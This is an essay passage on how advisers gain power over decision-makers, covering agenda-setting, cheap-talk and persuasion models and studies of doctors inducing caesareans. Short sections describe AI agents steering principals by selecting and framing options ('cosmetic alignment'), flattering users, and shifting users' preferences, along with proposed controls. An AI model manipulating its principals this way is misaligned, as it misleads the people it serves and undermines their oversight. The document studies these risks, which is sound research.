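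Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that proposes to replace an old bridge. Voters can accept its plan or keep the bridge they have. The worse the old bridge, the more they will pay for the new one, although standard cost-benefit analysis suggests that the best size for a new bridge does not depend on the condition of the old one. In the model, officials cannot affect the fallback. Real officials sometimes can, by postponing repairs or describing the old bridge as more dangerous than it is, and the model implies that they would gain from doing so.

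The model also casts doubt on a popular reform. In the 1970s the United States Congress was considering legislation to review federal programmes from a base of zero at least every five years, to eliminate wasteful ones. Romer and Rosenthal argued that this might give the agencies more power. A legislature unwilling to lose an important programme would have to accept whatever figure the agency proposed, unless it had time to work out its own. They thought a fallback above zero would control spending on important programmes better.

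They proposed a test of the model but had not yet carried it out. Oregon let each school district raise a certain amount without a vote, based on the district's finances in 1916. If the model is right, districts with a low limit should spend more than similar districts with a high one, because their voters face a worse fallback.

Rosenthal (2012) wrote in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Its predictions depend on what each side wants and knows, on the rules, and on whether voters look ahead. A minister who expects to deal with the same officials for three years might refuse 150 now and put up with 40 for a year, so that they learn to ask for 110 next time. The officials may also misjudge her limit. If they propose 150 because they think she will accept up to 160, but she will accept only 140, they are left with 40. Officials who are unsure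 of her limit therefore have a reason to ask for less.

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), two researchers at the Spanish bank Santander, describe the same kind of control in AI systems in *Towards Selection as Power*. They define an agent's "selection power" as its capacity to influence outcomes by shaping the possible options, controlling which of them it presents, and framing the ones it presents. Y is the set of all admissible options, and S is the smaller set the agent shows the person deciding. A "selection function" produces S from the agent's internal state and its circumstances, and the agent has selection power when it alone controls that function. They call one resulting failure "cosmetic alignment", in which every option in S complies with every rule and the agent explains each one properly, but outcomes still drift away from what the principal intended because of what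 the agent left out or how it framed the rest.

They also propose a remedy in which software outside the agent generates the candidates, the process uses random numbers that the agent cannot predict, and taking no action is always a possible outcome. They report that in their own tests on financial scenarios, this design kept the agent from fixing an outcome with certainty, although some concentration on particular options remained. Generating candidates outside the agent works like lowering the minister's drafting cost. The right to take no action helps much less, since the minister always had that right and still ended up with 40. The definition describes what to look for, but it cannot be used to calculate how much an agent gains because it leaves out the principal's fallback and her cost of finding another option.

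### An overloaded principal

The minister in Romer and Rosenthal's model knows exactly what she wants, but most principals rely on advisers because they do not know which option is best. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal and an adviser who both investigate a set of projects that seem identical at the start, although some would do harm. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The adviser has probability e of learning the same.

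The principal learns the answer with probability E and the adviser learns it with probability e. If the principal learns it, she picks her own favourite whatever the adviser says. If only the adviser learns it, he recommends his favourite and she approves it. If neither does, nothing happens. The adviser's view therefore settles the matter with probability (1−E)e. If a minister has a 0.2 chance of learning the answer and her official has a 0.8 chance, the official has most of the real authority even though the minister has all the formal authority. He settles the matter with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, she settles it with probability 0.2, and nothing happens with probability 0.16.

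The minister may still be much better off with the official than without him. Suppose her favourite project is worth 100 to her and his favourite is worth 50 to her on average. Without him she would get 20 on average, from a 0.2 chance of 100. With him she gets another 0.64 × 50 = 32, for a total of 52. In the simplest version of the model only two projects are any good, and these figures mean that the minister and the official favour the same project half the time. The official settles 64 cases out of 100, but a fully informed minister would have chosen differently in only 32 of them.

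The minister loses control as her workload grows. Suppose she has enough time for a 0.8 chance of learning the answer on one paper, and must divide that time equally among the papers when there are more. Officials also work harder when they expect to get their way. In a simple version of the model, the official's chance of knowing the answer is one minus the minister's.

| Papers on her desk | Chance she knows | Chance the official knows | Chance his view settles it |
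|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Her formal authority is the same from the first row to the last. Whether the change across the rows harms her depends on how closely the official's interests match hers. If his favourite is worth 90 to her, she would get 90 by never reading, because he would then always do the work. If she read enough to know the answer half the time, he would do half the work and she would get only 72.5. If his favourite is worth 50 to her, the same amount of reading would raise her payoff from 50 to 62.5. These figures don't count the time she spends reading.

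Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should give a boss somewhat more subordinates than she can supervise, because they can then expect her to be too busy to interfere. A promise to work fewer hours would not reassure them, since she could break it.

The result depends on the assumption that an uninformed principal prefers her adviser's favourite to doing nothing. If one of the projects the adviser likes would harm her, and he can prove what his proposals are worth, she can refuse to sign until he shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. Formal authority is therefore worth something even to a principal who knows very little. If he cannot prove anything and his favourites harm her on average, she should reject them all. The model also treats knowledge as all or nothing, while most ministers know a little about each proposal and could catch some bad ones without knowing which is best.

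In the model, officials have a motive for the secrecy that Weber complained about, even if they don't like secrets for their own sake. An official who has a 0.8 chance of knowing the answer gains from a better-informed minister only if her favourite project would give him more than 80 per cent of what his own would. Below that, he would rather she did not learn the answer.

Deadlines can also help the adviser. In an extension where the principal starts investigating only after she receives a proposal, having less time leads her to investigate less and sign sooner. An official with a proposal she would dislike might therefore want to submit it late. Aghion and Tirole point out that a late proposal could also make her suspicious and more attentive, but they do not work out which effect is stronger.

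### Talk from an adviser with a known bias

Aghion and Tirole's minister signs whatever an informed official recommends. A more suspicious minister would discount his advice, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what she could still learn from it. Suppose the right level of spending for her lies between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. Only the official knows the right level. He always wants 1/20 more than that, and she knows he does. He can say whatever he likes without penalty, but he can't prove it.

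If she took his figures at face value, he would add 1/20 to each of them. She would expect this and subtract 1/20, so he would add more, until precise figures meant nothing and only rough categories could carry information. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the official in effect reports only which interval the right level falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof but confirmed the theorem.

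*Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's MIT course (2024) derives the intervals for this case. When the minister hears a category, her best choice is its midpoint. At the boundary between two categories, the official must be indifferent between them, or he would move the boundary. Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by four times the bias, which here is 1/5. With three intervals, the shortest of length x, x + (x + 1/5) + (x + 2/5) = 1, so x is 2/15 and the boundaries are at 2/15 and 7/15. Four intervals would require a negative x, so the official can send at most three meaningful messages.

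If the largest possible budget is 150 million, the bias is 7.5 million and the boundaries are 20 and 70 million. The official can say "low", "medium" or "high", and the minister spends 10, 45 or 110 million accordingly. When the right level is exactly 70 million, the official would like 77.5 million. Since 45 and 110 million are equally far from that, he does not mind whether he says "medium" or "high".

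The minister's average choice is (2/15 × 10) + (5/15 × 45) + (8/15 × 110) = 75 million, which is also the average of the right levels. The official wants extra spending every year but on average gets none. The same is true with any listener who chooses the average right level given what she has heard, because those choices must average out to the overall average. His bias still does harm, because she spends 110 million in every "high" year, whether the right level was 71 or 149, and this vagueness hurts him as much as her.

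The model also allows less useful outcomes, such as the equilibrium economists call "babbling", in which the official says anything and the minister ignores him. Words in the model have no fixed meaning, and Dean (2017) remarks in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, that the sender could use the names of football teams.

The official gains nothing because the minister knows which way he leans and by how much. If she thought he was unbiased, she would believe his figures, and he would get his extra 7.5 million every year. A patient who does not know that her doctor earns more from surgery is in the same position as a minister who thinks her official is unbiased. An adviser with a hidden bias can therefore gain more than one whose bias is larger but well known.

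A minister who knows the official's bias may still do best to let him decide. With three categories, her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 19 million. If she let him decide, her error would be 7.5 million every year, always on the high side. Without any advice, it would be about 43 million. She should keep the decision only if his bias were larger than 43 million, and by then his advice would carry no information anyway. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) showed more generally that a principal does better to delegate than to listen, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. It also found that keeping a veto usually makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme. In a related model by Deimen and Szalay, talking and delegating lead to the same outcome, and the informed party gets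 its way whoever has formal authority.

Dessein's result gives another explanation for a minister who signs everything. She may have concluded that following a slightly biased expert is better than overruling him when she is poorly informed. In that case, the official gets his extra 7.5 million because she has decided that it is worth paying.

In theory, consulting a second adviser can work better than either talking with one or delegating to one. Suppose the minister asks two officials, acts on their reports if they match, and otherwise chooses something both would hate. Each then has a reason to tell the truth as long as he expects the other to. Weber's councils of rival experts relied on a similar idea. Wolitzky warns that an outcome that bad for both is not always realistic, but adds that a similar argument works when the range of possible decisions is large compared with the advisers'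 biases. The scheme fails if the officials agree on a story before the meeting, as Crossman suspected officials did.

### Recommending what the principal already likes

An adviser who always wants the principal to say yes can tell her nothing useful about a single proposal, but he can usefully compare two. Wolitzky gives an example from the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh. A seller has two goods, and a buyer will buy at most one. The seller gains equally from selling either, so he has no reason to lie about which one the buyer would prefer. His honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both the seller and the buyer gain.

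An adviser stops comparing options honestly when the decision-maker is more likely to accept one of them. *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), by Yeon-Koo Che, Wouter Dessein and Navin Kartik, models an adviser who shares the principal's view of the projects but does not care about her alternative of doing none of them, which she values. Suppose resurfacing is worth either 10 or 2 to both a minister and her official, and drainage is worth either 8 or 4, with each value equally likely. Only the official knows the values. The minister can spend the money on something else that is worth 7 to her and nothing to him.

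If the official always recommended the better project, a recommendation for resurfacing would mean that resurfacing was worth 10, and the minister would accept. A recommendation for drainage would mean that drainage was worth 6 on average, and she would refuse, since she can get 7 elsewhere. So he has a reason to recommend resurfacing even when it is worth only 2. In one equilibrium, the minister accepts resurfacing every time he recommends it and drainage half the time. When resurfacing is worth 2 and drainage is worth 4, he recommends resurfacing two times out of three, although he and the minister would both prefer drainage.

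The two projects have the same average value, so the minister did not start with a higher opinion of resurfacing. She is more likely to accept a recommendation for it because that recommendation is better evidence of the project's value. A record of the official's advice would show her accepting most of his recommendations, but this would partly reflect her influence over him, since he chose many of them because she would accept them. The official in this model panders although he knows better. Researchers have measured in experiments how AI systems flatter their users, which may or may not resemble what he does.

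### Choosing what to investigate

Officials also decide what to find out. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), modelled an adviser who designs a test and then reports the result truthfully. Suppose the minister approves a road scheme only if it has at least a 50 per cent chance of paying for itself, and 30 per cent of schemes would pay for themselves. With no further information she rejects them all. If the officials appraised every scheme perfectly, she would approve 30 out of 100.

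Instead the officials design a test that, out of 100 schemes, passes all 30 good ones and 30 of the 70 bad ones. A scheme that passes has exactly a 50 per cent chance of being good, so she approves it, and the officials win approval for 60 schemes. They could do this by setting a low pass mark, or by running pilots only on the roads where schemes tend to do well.

Nobody has lied to the minister, and she may know exactly how the test works. Her average belief about the schemes has not changed, since 60 schemes with a 50 per cent chance of being good and 40 with no chance average out to 30 per cent. In Crawford and Sobel's model, her average choice could not shift because it moved smoothly with her beliefs. Here she makes a yes-or-no decision with a threshold, so an adviser who brings as many schemes as possible just up to the threshold can change her decisions without changing her average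 belief.

The minister gains nothing from this test. She approves 60 schemes, but each has exactly a 50 per cent chance of being good, which is worth no more to her than a rejection. She would do better to insist on a 75 per cent chance. The officials could then get at most 40 schemes approved, of which 30 would be good. But this works only if they believe she will keep to that standard, even though she would rather approve a scheme with a 60 per cent chance than reject it.

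The officials' gain depends on a commitment to choose the test in advance and report every result. Wolitzky notes that this assumption is often inappropriate. If they could hide failures or repeat the test until a scheme passed, a pass would mean nothing and the minister would reject every scheme. The officials therefore have power because they report the results honestly. Rules that require researchers to publish their methods in advance and report all their results stop advisers from hiding failures, but they also make the results more persuasive, and whoever designs the test can still choose one that suits him. The minister is protected if she can choose the question herself or ask someone else to run another test.

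### When the preferences change

In all these models, the adviser can change the principal's options or beliefs but not what she wants. The minister who preferred 100 million at the beginning still prefers it at the end. The models therefore leave out the power that interested Lukes most, the power to shape what people want. Health economists have modelled doctors who can increase how much treatment their patients want, but usually treat the change as a shift in demand and do not ask whether the patient is better off for wanting more.

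A reward function is a formal statement of what someone wants, which gives each outcome a score. Researchers often assume that it stays fixed while an AI system learns to serve it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and co-authors let it change over time, partly because of what the system does.

An adviser who can change what a decision-maker wants has another way to satisfy her. Suppose the minister wants to spend 100 million on roads next year but the treasury will give her only 90 million. An adviser whose job is to leave her satisfied could look for the missing 10 million, or he could spend the year persuading her that 90 million is the right amount. Both would leave her equally satisfied, and the second may take less work. Carroll and co-authors showed that standard methods of training AI systems, which assume that preferences do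 not change, can reward a system for influencing what its users want in ways they may not welcome, even if nobody intended this.

Judging whether an adviser served a minister well requires choosing which of her preferences count. If she wanted to spend 100 million before reading a year of her officials' papers and wants to spend 150 million afterwards, spending 150 million is a bad result by her earlier preferences and a perfect one by her later ones. A third option is to judge each decision by her preferences at the time, so that the adviser does well whenever she gets what she wants that year, however she came to want it.

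Each standard gives the wrong answer in some ordinary case. Judging by her earlier preferences would mean condemning officials who taught her about frost damage, even if she now prefers a sturdier surface for good reasons. If her later preferences are the standard, any manipulation that worked is excused. Someone might instead require that she find the change acceptable both before and after it. That would rule out most manipulation, but also some education, since people often resist lessons they are later glad to have learned. Carroll and co-authors compared eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when preferences change, and found that every one either allowed influence that seems undesirable or made the system too cautious to be useful.

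The informed-principal test compares what a minister wants with what she would want if she knew as much as her adviser. But what she would want may depend on the order in which she learns the facts. A minister who starts with photographs of road accidents and one who starts with the figures for hospital waiting lists may end up knowing the same facts and wanting different budgets. If so, there is no single informed minister to compare the real one with, and whoever chooses the order of the papers has some control that the test cannot detect. The models do not show how common this is.

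Carroll and co-authors suggest that planning over a shorter period could partly limit a system's incentive to change what users want. A system that optimizes only its next answer has no reason to change what a user will want next month, while one that plans over a year might. A minister may hold a post for two years, but her department's views about roads can last for twenty. Its officials can use her first year to shape what she will want in her second.

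## Statistical studies of doctors and the demand for treatment

In the formal models, everyone knows exactly how biased the adviser is, but with real advisers, researchers have to estimate the bias and its effects. Economists have worked on this longest with doctors, because hospitals record millions of treatments and many doctors earn more when a patient agrees to treatment.

### Buying more and wanting more

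Suppose a patient pays $40 per doctor's visit and goes twice a year. If her insurer lowers the charge to $10, she may go four times because visits are cheaper, though what she wants has not changed. If the charge stays at $40 but her doctor tells her that her blood pressure needs checking every three months, she may also go four times, this time because he has changed what she wants. Economists draw the response to price as a movement along her demand curve and the response to advice as a shift of the whole curve.

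The shift is not necessarily bad for the patient. Johnson (2014), in *Physician-Induced Demand*, a review of the evidence, uses the health economist Thomas McGuire's definition of supplier-induced demand, in which a doctor influences demand "against the physician's interpretation of the best interests of the patient". By this definition, a doctor has not induced demand if he talks a reluctant patient into a useful operation, or if he recommends a useless one because he believes it will help.

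Doctors can also change how much treatment patients get without changing what they want. *Physician agency* (McGuire 2000) lists two ways. A doctor can set the amount and let the patient take it or leave it, because patients cannot resell treatment to one another. Romer and Rosenthal's school officials made voters the same kind of offer. A doctor can also change the quality of care, which affects how much of it the patient buys. Both methods work even on patients who understand their condition perfectly. A rise in treatment after a change in doctors' pay therefore shows that money affects doctors, but they may not have shaped patients' preferences.

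### Conscience and the fee

Pauly (1980) argued in *Physician Information and the Consumer's Demand for Care* that if patients believed everything doctors told them, only doctors' scruples would keep demand below the level that maximised doctors' incomes. McGuire and Pauly (1991) turned this into a model in which a doctor values income but dislikes inducing demand, and so induces it only until the income from one more treatment is no longer worth the discomfort.

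Suppose a surgeon earns $1,000 per operation and performs 100 a year that his patients would want if they knew what he knows. He can talk other patients into operations they do not need, but this troubles him. The first troubles him as much as losing $50 would, the second as much as losing $100, and so on. He stops after the 20th, which troubles him as much as losing $1,000, and performs 120 operations in all. If the fee falls to $800, he stops after the 16th, and the total falls to 116.

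A surgeon with a large mortgage might behave differently. If he is determined to keep earning $120,000, he needs 150 operations at $800 each, so he induces 50 instead of 20. McGuire and Pauly showed that both surgeons are limiting cases of one model. They differ in the income effect, which is how much more an extra dollar matters to a doctor who has become poorer. A doctor with no income effect maximises profit and does fewer operations after a fee cut, while one with a very strong income effect aims at a target income and does more. Most doctors are presumably somewhere in between, where the two pressures may cancel out. Finding no change after a fee cut therefore does not show that doctors do not induce demand.

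The model makes a clearer prediction when only one insurer cuts its fee. The surgeon loses income, but operations on other insurers' patients pay as much as before, so he should do more of them. Johnson describes Winnie Yip's study of heart surgeons after Medicare, the American public insurer for the elderly, cut their fees in 1990. They operated more on both Medicare and privately insured patients, and recovered on average 70 per cent of their lost income. By contrast, when Medicaid, the public insurer for the poor, raised its fee for caesareans by 10 per cent, its patients had 8.4 per cent more of them. Medicaid patients are a small part of most obstetricians' practices, so the model would predict a weak income effect and a rise in volume with the fee. But obstetricians with fully informed patients might have responded the same way.

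McGuire's review rejected the idea that doctors aim for a target income, and surgeons may work more after a fee cut for other reasons. Clemens and Gottlieb found that when fees fell, surgeons spent more hours on patients but invested less in their own skills on the job and became less likely to take new patients. This looks like people winding down a career that has become less rewarding, an explanation that Clemens and Gottlieb thought fitted their data better than a target income did. Patients who pay a share of the fee may also respond to a cut.

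### More surgeons, more operations

Researchers can avoid the problem of fees by looking at places where doctors have more competition. If surgeons move to an area because they like living there, each will have fewer patients, and the income effect should lead them to recommend more surgery. Fuchs (1978) tested this in *The Supply of Surgeons and the Demand for Operations*, using household interviews from 1963 and 1970 in 22 areas that together covered the whole United States. He estimated that 10 per cent more surgeons per head led to about 3 per cent more operations. Fees were higher where there were more surgeons, although extra supply normally lowers prices.

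Fuchs chose surgery because it weakened two innocent explanations for why people get more treatment where there are more doctors. The first is that where doctors are scarce, an extra doctor treats patients who were already waiting. But American surgeons performed only 150 to 200 operations a year and considered 400 to 500 a full workload, so there was little sign of a queue. The second is availability. A nearby doctor saves patients travel and waiting time, so they may go more often even if the fee is the same. This matters a great deal for a ten-minute consultation, but Fuchs argued that it matters much less for an operation, because the days in hospital and the fear of surgery outweigh the journey.

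Surgeons may also have moved to places where people wanted more surgery. To deal with this, Fuchs predicted the number of surgeons in each area from things that make it pleasant to live in, such as whether it was a city and how much its hotels earned. He compared operations with this predicted number instead of the actual one. This works only if hotel earnings have no other connection with surgery, but areas that attract visitors may be richer or have residents with better insurance. *The Relative Importance of Physician-induced Demand in the Demand for Medical Care* describes the general objection that a link between doctors and treatment across areas may reflect tastes, illness, income or insurance. *Physician induced demand for medical care* argues that data on whole areas cannot separate inducement from other explanations.

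Jerry Cromwell and Janet Mitchell later used more data and smaller areas and found an effect of 1.3 per cent, less than half of Fuchs's. Dranove and Wehner (1994), in *Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths*, cast more serious doubt on the two-step method by applying it to the number of births, which obstetricians can hardly affect by giving advice. The results still implied that more obstetricians caused more births. Dranove and Wehner suggested that the method could not adequately predict where doctors settle for reasons unrelated to demand, and that it dealt badly with patients who cross from one area to another for treatment. Fuchs had known about the second problem. He calculated that people outside metropolitan areas had about 30 per cent of their operations inside them, and he tried to adjust for it.

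Dranove and Wehner's result means that Fuchs's 3 per cent could have appeared even if no surgeon had ever given self-interested advice, though it does not show that surgeons never induce demand. Fuchs's design meets none of the three tests of power, because it compares places and cannot show what any patient would have chosen with different options or more knowledge.

### Falling births and rising caesareans

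Researchers next improved these studies by finding a loss of income that neither doctors' choices nor better patient health had caused. They used the fall in American fertility, from 1.84 births per 100 people in 1970 to 1.59 in 1982, a drop of 13.5 per cent. Obstetricians earned about half their income from childbirth. A caesarean paid them about 40 per cent more than a normal delivery and often took less time, and doctors could schedule it. In 1970 obstetricians delivered 5.5 per cent of babies by caesarean, and the rate rose by over 240 per cent in the next 12 years.

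Gruber and Owings (1994), in *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*, adapted McGuire and Pauly's model to these doctors. A doctor's utility U(Y, I) rises with income Y and falls with the total amount of inducement I. The share of births by caesarean, a, rises with the effort he puts into persuading each mother. A caesarean earns him Y_C and a normal delivery Y_N, after allowing for his time. He increases the persuasion per mother until

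U_Y × a′ × (Y_C − Y_N) = −U_I

where U_Y is the value to him of an extra dollar, a′ is how far a little more persuasion raises the share of caesareans, and −U_I is the cost to his conscience. When births fall, an extra dollar is worth more to him. With fewer mothers his total inducement also falls, so the last bit troubles him less. Both changes lead him to persuade each remaining mother harder.

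To test this, Gruber and Owings compared changes within each state, using hospital records of more than 250,000 births. National figures would not have been enough, because other changes in the 1970s, such as the fear of lawsuits and new machines that monitored the baby's heartbeat, might also have raised the caesarean rate. In North Carolina, for example, fertility fell until 1976 and then stayed flat. In Kansas it fell much faster, then rose, and by 1982 it was higher than in 1970. If the model is right, Kansas should have had a larger rise in caesareans at first and a smaller one later, relative to the national trend.

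Jonathan Gruber and Maria Owings found that a 10 per cent fall in fertility was associated with a rise of 0.97 percentage points in the caesarean rate. The link was as strong when fertility was rising as when it was falling, so doctors apparently performed fewer caesareans when births increased. It was also stronger where caesareans paid better. The same fall in fertility was associated with a rise of 1.15 points among privately insured mothers but 0.65 points among uninsured mothers, whose bills often went unpaid.

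One rival explanation is that the women who stopped having children were those with easy births. Gruber and Owings adjusted for mothers' ages, the share of very small and very large babies in each state, and the share of first births, and the result hardly changed. Doctors diagnosed more distress in mothers and babies where births were falling. The remaining births may really have been riskier, or doctors who wanted to operate may have recorded a reason to. If they did, the operations would have seemed justified to anyone who checked the records later.

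The effect is modest. Falling fertility explains about 16 per cent of the rise in first caesareans over the period. The share is 32 per cent if the growing number of obstetricians also counts as outside pressure on their incomes. Gruber and Owings calculate that a 10 per cent fall in births cost an obstetrician about 5 per cent of income, and that the extra caesareans recovered only about 0.5 per cent of income.

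This design partly meets the option test. Similar mothers made different choices when their advisers' interests changed, which is strong evidence that the advisers influenced those choices. But no one besides the advisers drew up the options, and the study cannot show what the mothers would have wanted if they had known more.

### When births and caesareans fell together

According to the National Center for Health Statistics, the American birth rate fell by about a tenth between 1989 and 1996. The caesarean rate also fell, from 22.8 to 20.7 per cent, although a simple reading of the model predicts that caesareans will rise whenever births fall. Gruber and Owings's estimate implies that the rate should have risen by about one percentage point.

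Managed care may explain this. Managed care insurers, which spread quickly in the 1990s, limited what doctors could charge or do, and some employed doctors on salaries. If a caesarean earns a doctor nothing extra, Y_C − Y_N in the equation is zero or even negative, and a fall in births gives him no reason to perform more of them. But Hirth and Chernew (1999) described how doctors who lose patients to managed care might protect their incomes by treating their remaining patients more aggressively, if those patients know little about what works.

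Managed care is unlikely to explain the whole fall. A later study found that, in California, mothers in insurer-owned hospitals had a caesarean rate about 5 points lower than similar mothers in other hospitals. For a gap of that size to produce the whole national fall of 2.1 points, about 40 per cent of American births would have had to move into such hospitals. Doctors had also changed their minds about women who had already had a caesarean. In 1984 about 96 per cent of these women had another at the next birth, but by 1996 more than a quarter gave birth vaginally. Insurers encouraged this too, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The national fall is consistent with Gruber and Owings's results, because their method removes national trends, but it shows that the pressure they measured is weak enough for other changes to hide it.

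### When the patient is a doctor

Gruber and Owings measured what doctors did when their incomes fell, which does not show how much demand doctors induce in ordinary years. The informed-principal test can measure this if patients who are doctors themselves want what other patients would want if they knew more.

Early studies comparing doctors' families with other people gave conflicting results. In 1974 John Bunker and Byron Brown compared doctors' families with those of lawyers, ministers and businessmen in the same county, and found that the doctors' families had at least as many operations. They concluded that doctors must want more medical care for other reasons. In a Swiss survey published in 1993, the average person was about a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have had one of seven major operations. Both comparisons could be misleading, since doctors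 differ from other people in health, income and insurance, and may pay less for care.

Johnson and Rehavi (2015), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, partly corrected this fault by studying a single event, first births, with detailed medical records. They matched the names of mothers who gave birth in California between 1996 and 2005 with the state's list of licensed doctors. They then compared the 3,286 mothers who were doctors with about 579,000 others from families where at least one parent had a degree. A patient in labour can hardly go and get a second opinion, so what she already knows matters more than usual.

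In their model, even a few informed patients can protect the others, because the obstetrician cannot tell which patients are informed, and an informed patient will refuse an unsuitable caesarean and think less of him. In the simplest version, if he gains 1 unit from a caesarean and believes that a patient is informed with probability p, he will recommend surgery to patients who fall short of the proper medical threshold by up to (1 − p)/2p units. If one in ten similar patients is informed, the shortfall can be 4.5 units, but if half are informed it is only 0.5, and if nine in ten are informed it is about 0.06. Whatever the share of informed patients, he recommends surgery in clear-cut cases, and his discretion lies in the cases near the threshold.

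Johnson and Rehavi summarise their result as about 10 per cent fewer caesareans for mothers who are doctors. In the California data, the gap was 7 per cent for all caesareans and 11 per cent for unscheduled ones, which obstetricians decide on after labour has begun. The whole difference came from unscheduled operations, so it was not explained by mothers who were doctors disliking planned surgery. Their choice of hospital and obstetrician accounted for only a fifth to a quarter of the gap. In Texas, where the records name the attending obstetrician, mothers who were doctors had 6.5 per cent fewer caesareans than other mothers with the same obstetrician.

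The kind of medical knowledge a mother had also mattered. In Texas, mothers who were doctors in specialties close to childbirth or surgery had caesarean rates 3 to 4 percentage points below those of other educated mothers, while the rates for doctors in distant specialties were only slightly lower. Wives of doctors in the relevant specialties also had fewer caesareans. This makes it less likely that hospitals were merely deferring to colleagues, since they would presumably defer to psychiatrists as well.

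The most interesting comparison is between types of hospital. About 15 per cent of births in California were in hospitals owned by a health maintenance organisation, an insurer that provides care itself for a fixed premium. Almost all its doctors were salaried, and medical groups could earn more by staying under budget, so there was an incentive to avoid caesareans. An earlier version of the paper, Johnson and Rehavi (2013), gives the rates before adjustment for differences between the mothers.

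| Share of first births by caesarean | Mothers who are doctors | Other educated mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals not owned by an insurer | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Hospitals owned by an insurer | 31.1% | 26.1% |

After adjustment, the caesarean rate for mothers who were not doctors was about 5 percentage points lower in the insurer's hospitals than elsewhere, while the rate for mothers who were doctors was about the same in both. Obstetricians apparently steered uninformed patients toward whichever type of delivery suited the hospital or themselves, and had much less effect on informed ones. Fuchs had pointed out in 1978 that doctors can shift demand down as well as up.

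The mothers' and babies' health records suggest that the extra caesareans outside the insurer's hospitals did harm. Mothers there who were doctors had fewer infections and fewer severe tears than other mothers, and fewer of their babies had injuries or needed a breathing tube. Inside the insurer's hospitals, mothers who were not doctors had more severe tears and more heavy bleeding after birth than mothers elsewhere, so avoiding surgery did harm too. Mothers who were doctors avoided the extra bleeding.

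Because the gap reverses, it is harder to explain by some other trait of doctors. If they disliked surgery, tolerated risk better or were less likely to sue, they should have had fewer caesareans everywhere. But the reversal rests on only about 520 mothers who were doctors and gave birth in the insurer's hospitals, so their caesarean rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. Johnson and Rehavi also could not rule out professional courtesy, in which an obstetrician takes more care with a colleague regardless of how much the colleague knows about childbirth. They reported that ancillary treatments and hospital charges were no higher for these patients, which rules out courtesy that adds to the bill, but obstetricians may still have been more patient with them.

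In a more recent study, *Drivers of Racial Differences in C-Sections* (2024), Adriana Corredor-Waldron, Janet Currie and Molly Schnell found that black mothers in New Jersey with unscheduled deliveries were 25 per cent more likely than white mothers to have a caesarean. The gap was largest among the mothers at lowest risk. It disappeared when the delivery coincided with a scheduled caesarean, which made it harder for the hospital to start another operation. A mother's medical condition does not depend on whether the operating room is in use, so the gap must have come largely from what doctors chose to do when a room was free. The extra operations on low-risk women made mothers' and babies' health worse.

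This study comes closer to the option test than Gruber and Owings did, because the cost of one option changed for reasons unrelated to the mother. It does not show why the doctors chose as they did. They may have wanted the fee, judged black mothers to be at higher risk, or listened to them less.

None of these studies meets the disagreement test, because hospital records show the treatment a patient received but not what the doctor first proposed or whether the patient objected. A mother who argued and then gave in appears the same in the records as one who asked for the operation.

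### How much treatment doctors induce

Johnson and Rehavi's figures give a best estimate that inducement accounts for about a tenth of caesareans among educated mothers who are not doctors. The true figure may be higher. These mothers still know something about childbirth, and mothers who are doctors also follow the hospital's customs to some extent. The researchers also probably misidentified some mothers as doctors, which would shrink the measured gap between the two groups. If professional courtesy explains part of the gap, the true figure is lower.

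Inducement varies with the adviser's motive and room for judgement. The heart surgeons Yip studied recovered 70 per cent of their lost income, while the obstetricians Gruber and Owings studied recovered about 10 per cent through caesareans, although they may have recovered more in other ways, such as gynaecological surgery. Convenience seems to matter little. Lefevre (2014), in *Physician induced demand for cesarean sections*, examined more than 1.3 million deliveries and found that doctors performed almost no extra caesareans for their own convenience in the days before leisure periods.

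The harm to patients may be far larger than the gain to advisers. Johnson and Rehavi calculate that obstetricians earn about $30 million a year in fees from the extra caesareans, and that treating all mothers the way mothers who are doctors are treated would reduce charges by nearly $2 billion. Hospitals charge more than insurers pay, so the real saving would be smaller, but still far larger than the fees. Obstetricians gain a few dollars per mother on average, and it might not take much to outweigh that gain.

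Inducement explains less about why treatment grows over time. The American caesarean rate rose from about one birth in five in 1996 to nearly one in three, and Johnson and Rehavi doubt that either patients' knowledge or doctors' incentives changed enough to account for it. They suggest that one possible cause is hospital policies and standards of care, which also affect mothers who are doctors.

### Doctors who believe their own advice

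McGuire's definition excludes a doctor who gives bad advice in good faith. But his patient and the patient of a doctor who wanted the fee both have the same operation because their doctors recommended it. The Incidental Economist's *Physician behavior and demand inducement* argues that doctors may induce demand without a financial motive when patients defer to them. It cites John Wennberg, who studied why treatment rates differ between places and rejected the idea that a doctor can act as a perfect agent, choosing what the patient would have chosen.

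David Cutler, Jonathan Skinner, Ariel Dora Stern and David Wennberg, in *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* (2019), asked Medicare patients what care they would want in hypothetical cases and asked doctors what care they would recommend. They then compared the answers with Medicare spending in different regions. Patients' preferences explained little of the difference in spending. Doctors' beliefs about treatment explained more than any other factor they measured, including how doctors' practices were organised. They estimated that 35 per cent of Medicare spending at the end of life, and 12 per cent of all Medicare spending, was associated with beliefs that clinical evidence does not support.

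These figures come from comparisons between regions, as Fuchs's did, and share some of their weaknesses. Asking patients directly is an improvement, because Fuchs could only guess at differences in taste. But the survey cannot show where the doctors' beliefs came from. A surgeon who earns his living from an operation and sees grateful patients every week may come to believe in it more than the evidence warrants. The fee would then have affected his advice through his beliefs, and his conscience would not restrain him. In McGuire and Pauly's terms, he would go on recommending the operation long after a colleague who knew better had stopped.

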